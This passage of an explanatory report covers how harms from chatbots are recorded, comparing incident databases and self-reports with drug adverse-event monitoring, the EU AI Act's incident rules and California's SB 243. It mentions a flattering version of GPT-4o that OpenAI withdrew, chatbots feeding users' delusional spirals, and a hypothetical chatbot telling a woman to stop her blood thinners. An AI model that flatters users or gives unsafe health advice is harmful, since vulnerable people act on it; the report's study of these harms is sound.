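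Language also affects which harms get recorded. The Lebanese case is easy for English-speaking reporters to follow because it involves a suit in an American court. Reiter notes that Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, is not well known elsewhere. The OECD built its monitor on English-language news, so a harm involving Doubao would probably need foreign coverage to appear in it.

The number of entries in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of the number of victims. The database counts "large-scale mental health crises" allegedly associated with ChatGPT as one incident, the same as one man's bromide poisoning. Its tags can also mislead. Only four incidents list "ChatGPT users" as the harmed party, because the editors filed other victims under labels such as "OpenAI users" or, in the bromide case, "Unnamed 60-year-old male patient with bromism".

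### Self-reports to the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project collects reports directly from the public rather than relying on journalists to find cases first. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian in his twenties, set up a website with a form where people could anonymously describe delusions and other crises that followed chatbot use. He told Futurism that six of the first eight or so responses involved suicide or hospitalisation. Such a high proportion reflects who fills in the form more than the rate among chatbot users in general.

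The Observer's *AI Psychosis*, published in April 2026, put the collection at 376 self-reported cases. In early May the BBC reported 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. That is the latest count in press reports, so the current number is probably higher.

People can report a harm to the project only if they have linked it to a chatbot and heard of the project. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England, almost did neither. He had been talking to Grok for hours at a time, and by spring 2025 he had stopped sleeping and was behaving erratically. His family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home. His family also encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act that April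 but let him keep his devices.

Jim suspected the chatbot but couldn't explain why clearly to anyone. A few months later, he came across an article about Brisson in his phone's news feed. The two men spoke, and Jim told his mental health worker what he had learned. The worker agreed that his experience fitted other cases. His doctors now believe that heavy chatbot use caused his psychotic episode.

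A news story supplied the link that Jim's doctors had missed. The same story could lead someone else to blame a chatbot for an episode that had a different cause. Jim himself had a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder and a history of drug addiction, though he had never been psychotic before. The rise from 376 to 414 self-reports therefore doesn't show that delusional spirals are becoming more common.

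### How drug regulators use unreliable reports

Medicines regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. A valid adverse-event report needs only an identifiable patient, someone who reports the case, a suspected drug and a harmful event. The person reporting doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the harm. Manufacturers must by law pass on serious cases. In the UK and the US, doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

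Reviewers can then grade how likely it is that the drug was responsible. The grades in a widely used system from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala are roughly as follows:

| Grade | What the case has to show |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it fades when the patient stops the drug, and it is a specific, recognised effect |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event fades when the patient stops the drug |
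| Possible | The timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |

Two more categories cover reports with too little information to grade. On this scale, the link between sodium bromide and the poisoned man's psychosis would be at least "probable". The link between ibuprofen and the kidney trouble of the man with the sore knee would be "possible", because high blood pressure could also explain it. If the OECD's monitor used a similar scale, it could have labelled Tierney's entry "possible" or recorded that nobody had enough information to judge.

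The scale would need some changes for advice. To see whether a harm goes away, a patient can stop taking a drug and a user in a delusional spiral can stop talking to the chatbot, but someone who sold their shares or signed a settlement can't undo it months later.

Grading looks at one patient at a time, so it is of little use for harms that are common anyway. Regulators therefore also look for patterns across reports. One method is the proportional reporting ratio, which measures whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on all others. Suppose a database contains these reports:

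| | Mention seizures | Don't mention seizures |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 |

The ratio is:

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (40 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 8

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), who helped establish the method, treated a ratio of at least 2 as a signal worth investigating if there were at least three cases and chance was an unlikely explanation. A ratio of 8 would easily qualify.

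A ratio of eight doesn't mean that the drug makes seizures eight times more likely, because the ratio also depends on what people choose to report. If news coverage prompted 100 more people to report seizures they had already had, the drug would have 140 seizure reports out of 1,100 instead of 40 out of 1,000, and the ratio would rise to about 25. If instead 9,000 more people reported that the drug made them feel sick, seizures would make up 40 reports out of 10,000, and the ratio would drop to 0.8. The drug would be just as dangerous in all three cases. An epilepsy drug would have a high ratio even if it prevented most seizures, because the people who take it already have seizures. Reports about chatbots have the same problem if people in distress are more likely to use them.

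Many reactions also go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Drug reports are still useful because regulators treat a signal as a reason to do a study with a comparison group, not as proof of cause.

### What chatbots would need

The method would need somewhere to send reports. Americans can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, and some have done so about ChatGPT's effects on their mental health, so DeVerna and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they write that no channel allows users to report harm from AI health guidance. But the commission takes complaints about every kind of business and doesn't follow up patients. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists incident reporting among the safeguards that commercial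 chatbots lack. Users can give feedback to the company, but Reiter points out that companies treat this feedback as commercially sensitive.

Reports would also have to identify the model version. Suppose 30 of 200 reports on one version of ChatGPT mention delusions, compared with 300 of 10,000 reports on all other versions and chatbots:

(30 / 200) / (300 / 10,000) = 5

Now suppose that the reports name only the product. Of the 10,000 other reports, 3,800 concern other versions of ChatGPT, and delusions make up 3% of reports on those versions and on rival chatbots. ChatGPT as a whole then has 144 reports of delusions out of 4,000, or 3.6%, and the ratio is only 1.2 because the faulty version's reports are averaged with those on other versions.

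Few users could report which model version they had used. The poisoned man's physicians could only guess it from the dates, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. A company could solve this by adding a code that identifies the model and its settings to every reply. A user or doctor could then copy the code into a report without including the conversation.

The third gap is the lack of a record of exposure, meaning how many people received a certain kind of advice. Estimating risk requires this number, though calculating the reporting ratio does not. If 40 people relapse after asking a chatbot about stopping a medicine, the rate is 1 in 500 if 20,000 people asked, and 1 in 100,000 if four million did. The second rate could well be below the base rate. Regulators can estimate how many people take a drug from prescriptions and sales, but only the chatbot's operator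 can count how many people asked it about stopping one.

Even with all of this, a reporting system would miss harms that nobody suspects. The man with the sore knee might report the ibuprofen but not the chatbot. Reiter suggests extending existing product-safety systems to chatbots. Drug reports would be a sensible place to start. Adding one question about whether AI advice affected how the patient took the medicine would prompt people to look for a link when they file the report.

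### Article 73 of the EU's AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at most.

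As of December 2026, this has little practical effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

Suppose a woman in France asks a general-purpose chatbot in September 2026 whether she still needs her blood-thinning tablets. It tells her she can probably stop, and in December she has a stroke. Article 73 doesn't cover her case, and it probably wouldn't in 2028 either. Answering health questions is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot marketed for those purposes could fall under the EU's medical-device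 law, which already applies and has its own incident-reporting rules.

The three-month delay would not be a legal obstacle, because the 15 days run from when the company learns of the stroke, not from the conversation. But the company might not learn of it, because the woman has no duty to report it and her doctor may not know that she asked a chatbot. Even if she complains, the company makes the initial judgement about whether a causal link is reasonably likely, and it has an interest in deciding that one isn't.

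Article 55 of the Act comes closer to covering her. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The requirement could cover the stroke because it applies even if the chatbot isn't a high-risk system, but someone would still have to tell the company. The reports go to officials, not a public database, so her doctor couldn't search them for similar cases.

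### California's count of crisis referrals

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. This definition probably includes ChatGPT, although OpenAI could dispute that. JCOTS argues that separating companion chatbots from general ones makes little sense for policy, because people use both for companionship.

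From 1 July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports can't contain personal information.

Such a report would not include the stroke, because the law doesn't require reporting strokes. It also wouldn't include Bowen Wan's death or a suicide three months after a conversation. If the law had covered Adam Raine's conversations, OpenAI's count might have included some of ChatGPT's referrals, but not his death.

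The count is also hard to interpret, because it will rise if a company gets better at recognising suicidal users or if its chatbot makes more users suicidal. The figures could be useful if companies also reported how many users they have and some information about what happened to those users, but the law requires neither.

By the end of July 2026, according to JCOTS, 16 other states had enacted chatbot laws, mostly aimed at emotional harm such as dependence, self-harm and delusions. A reporting rule limited to those subjects would not cover bad advice about pensions or kidney health.

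### Access to one's own conversations

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to access their health conversations with AI systems, so that they can reconstruct a harmful exchange and show it to a clinician. Such access would have helped the poisoned man's physicians, provided the conversation still existed. Many users can already download their chat history, and people in the EU have a general right to a copy of their personal data.

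A right of access therefore helps most when companies must also keep conversations long enough. But storing everyone's health questions for years in case a few turn out to matter would expose far more people to leaks and court orders. DeVerna and colleagues warn of leaks and insurance discrimination, and note that the privacy rules that protect medical records don't cover mainstream chatbots. Letting users choose longer storage would reduce that risk, though people seldom know at the time which conversation they will need.

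The right would also have to extend to someone after the user dies. Wan's parents found her conversations because they could open her phone.

### Adverse-event reports for chatbots

Their second proposal is to collect, combine and investigate harmful exchanges the way regulators handle adverse drug events. Companies would also disclose how their models answer health questions and which exchanges they have flagged internally.

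A serious objection to having hospitals ask patients about chatbot use is that it would produce many false attributions. Suppose that 20% of heart attack patients had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year. If hospitals asked 10,000 of these patients, about 2,000 would say yes, even if no chatbot had ever contributed to a heart attack. Some would sincerely blame the chatbot, and a few might sue.

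Drug regulators have the same problem and manage it by treating reports as suspicions. That would work for chatbots only if the people who used the reports also treated them as suspicions. The OECD's entries show how easily a possible link gets restated as a cause, and a public database that named a company in thousands of unverified reports of deaths would encourage more of this. It would help to publish a causality grade with each report and to ask what advice the patient received and whether they followed it.

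Over-reporting could also overwhelm the people who have to read the reports. Suppose OpenAI had to submit one exchange for each of the roughly 560,000 users a week who, by its own estimate, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each:

560,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 93,000 hours a week

That is full-time work for more than 2,300 people, and they could not tell from most of what they read whether anyone was harmed. It would make more sense for companies to publish totals for flagged conversations and send individual reports only when they learn of a serious outcome.

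A reporting system can receive too many reports of one harm and too few of another. After a wave of news stories about delusions, for example, it might receive thousands of doubtful reports of psychosis and none of late cancer diagnoses or kidney damage.

### Access for independent researchers

DeVerna and colleagues don't think disclosure by companies is enough, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as a harm. They want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems the public uses, in every language those systems serve. Researchers could then supply the missing exposure figures by counting, for example, how many people asked about stopping a seizure drug and how often each model version told them to see a doctor, without waiting for anyone to complain. Such access might also have shown whether GPT-4o gave Chinese speakers more dangerous advice, as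 Wan's parents suspect.

Researcher access avoids much of the false attribution, since nobody has to blame a particular reply for a particular illness. The privacy objection is stronger than for the other proposals, because researchers would see the conversations of people who had never reported any harm. DeVerna and colleagues accept that the rules must specify who gets access, to what, and with what protections. Companies could let researchers run approved analyses on company computers and take away only totals, though the researchers would then have to trust the company's data.

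Researchers may not get data even when they have a legal right to it. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give them access, but DeVerna and colleagues report that compliance has fallen well short of the requirement.
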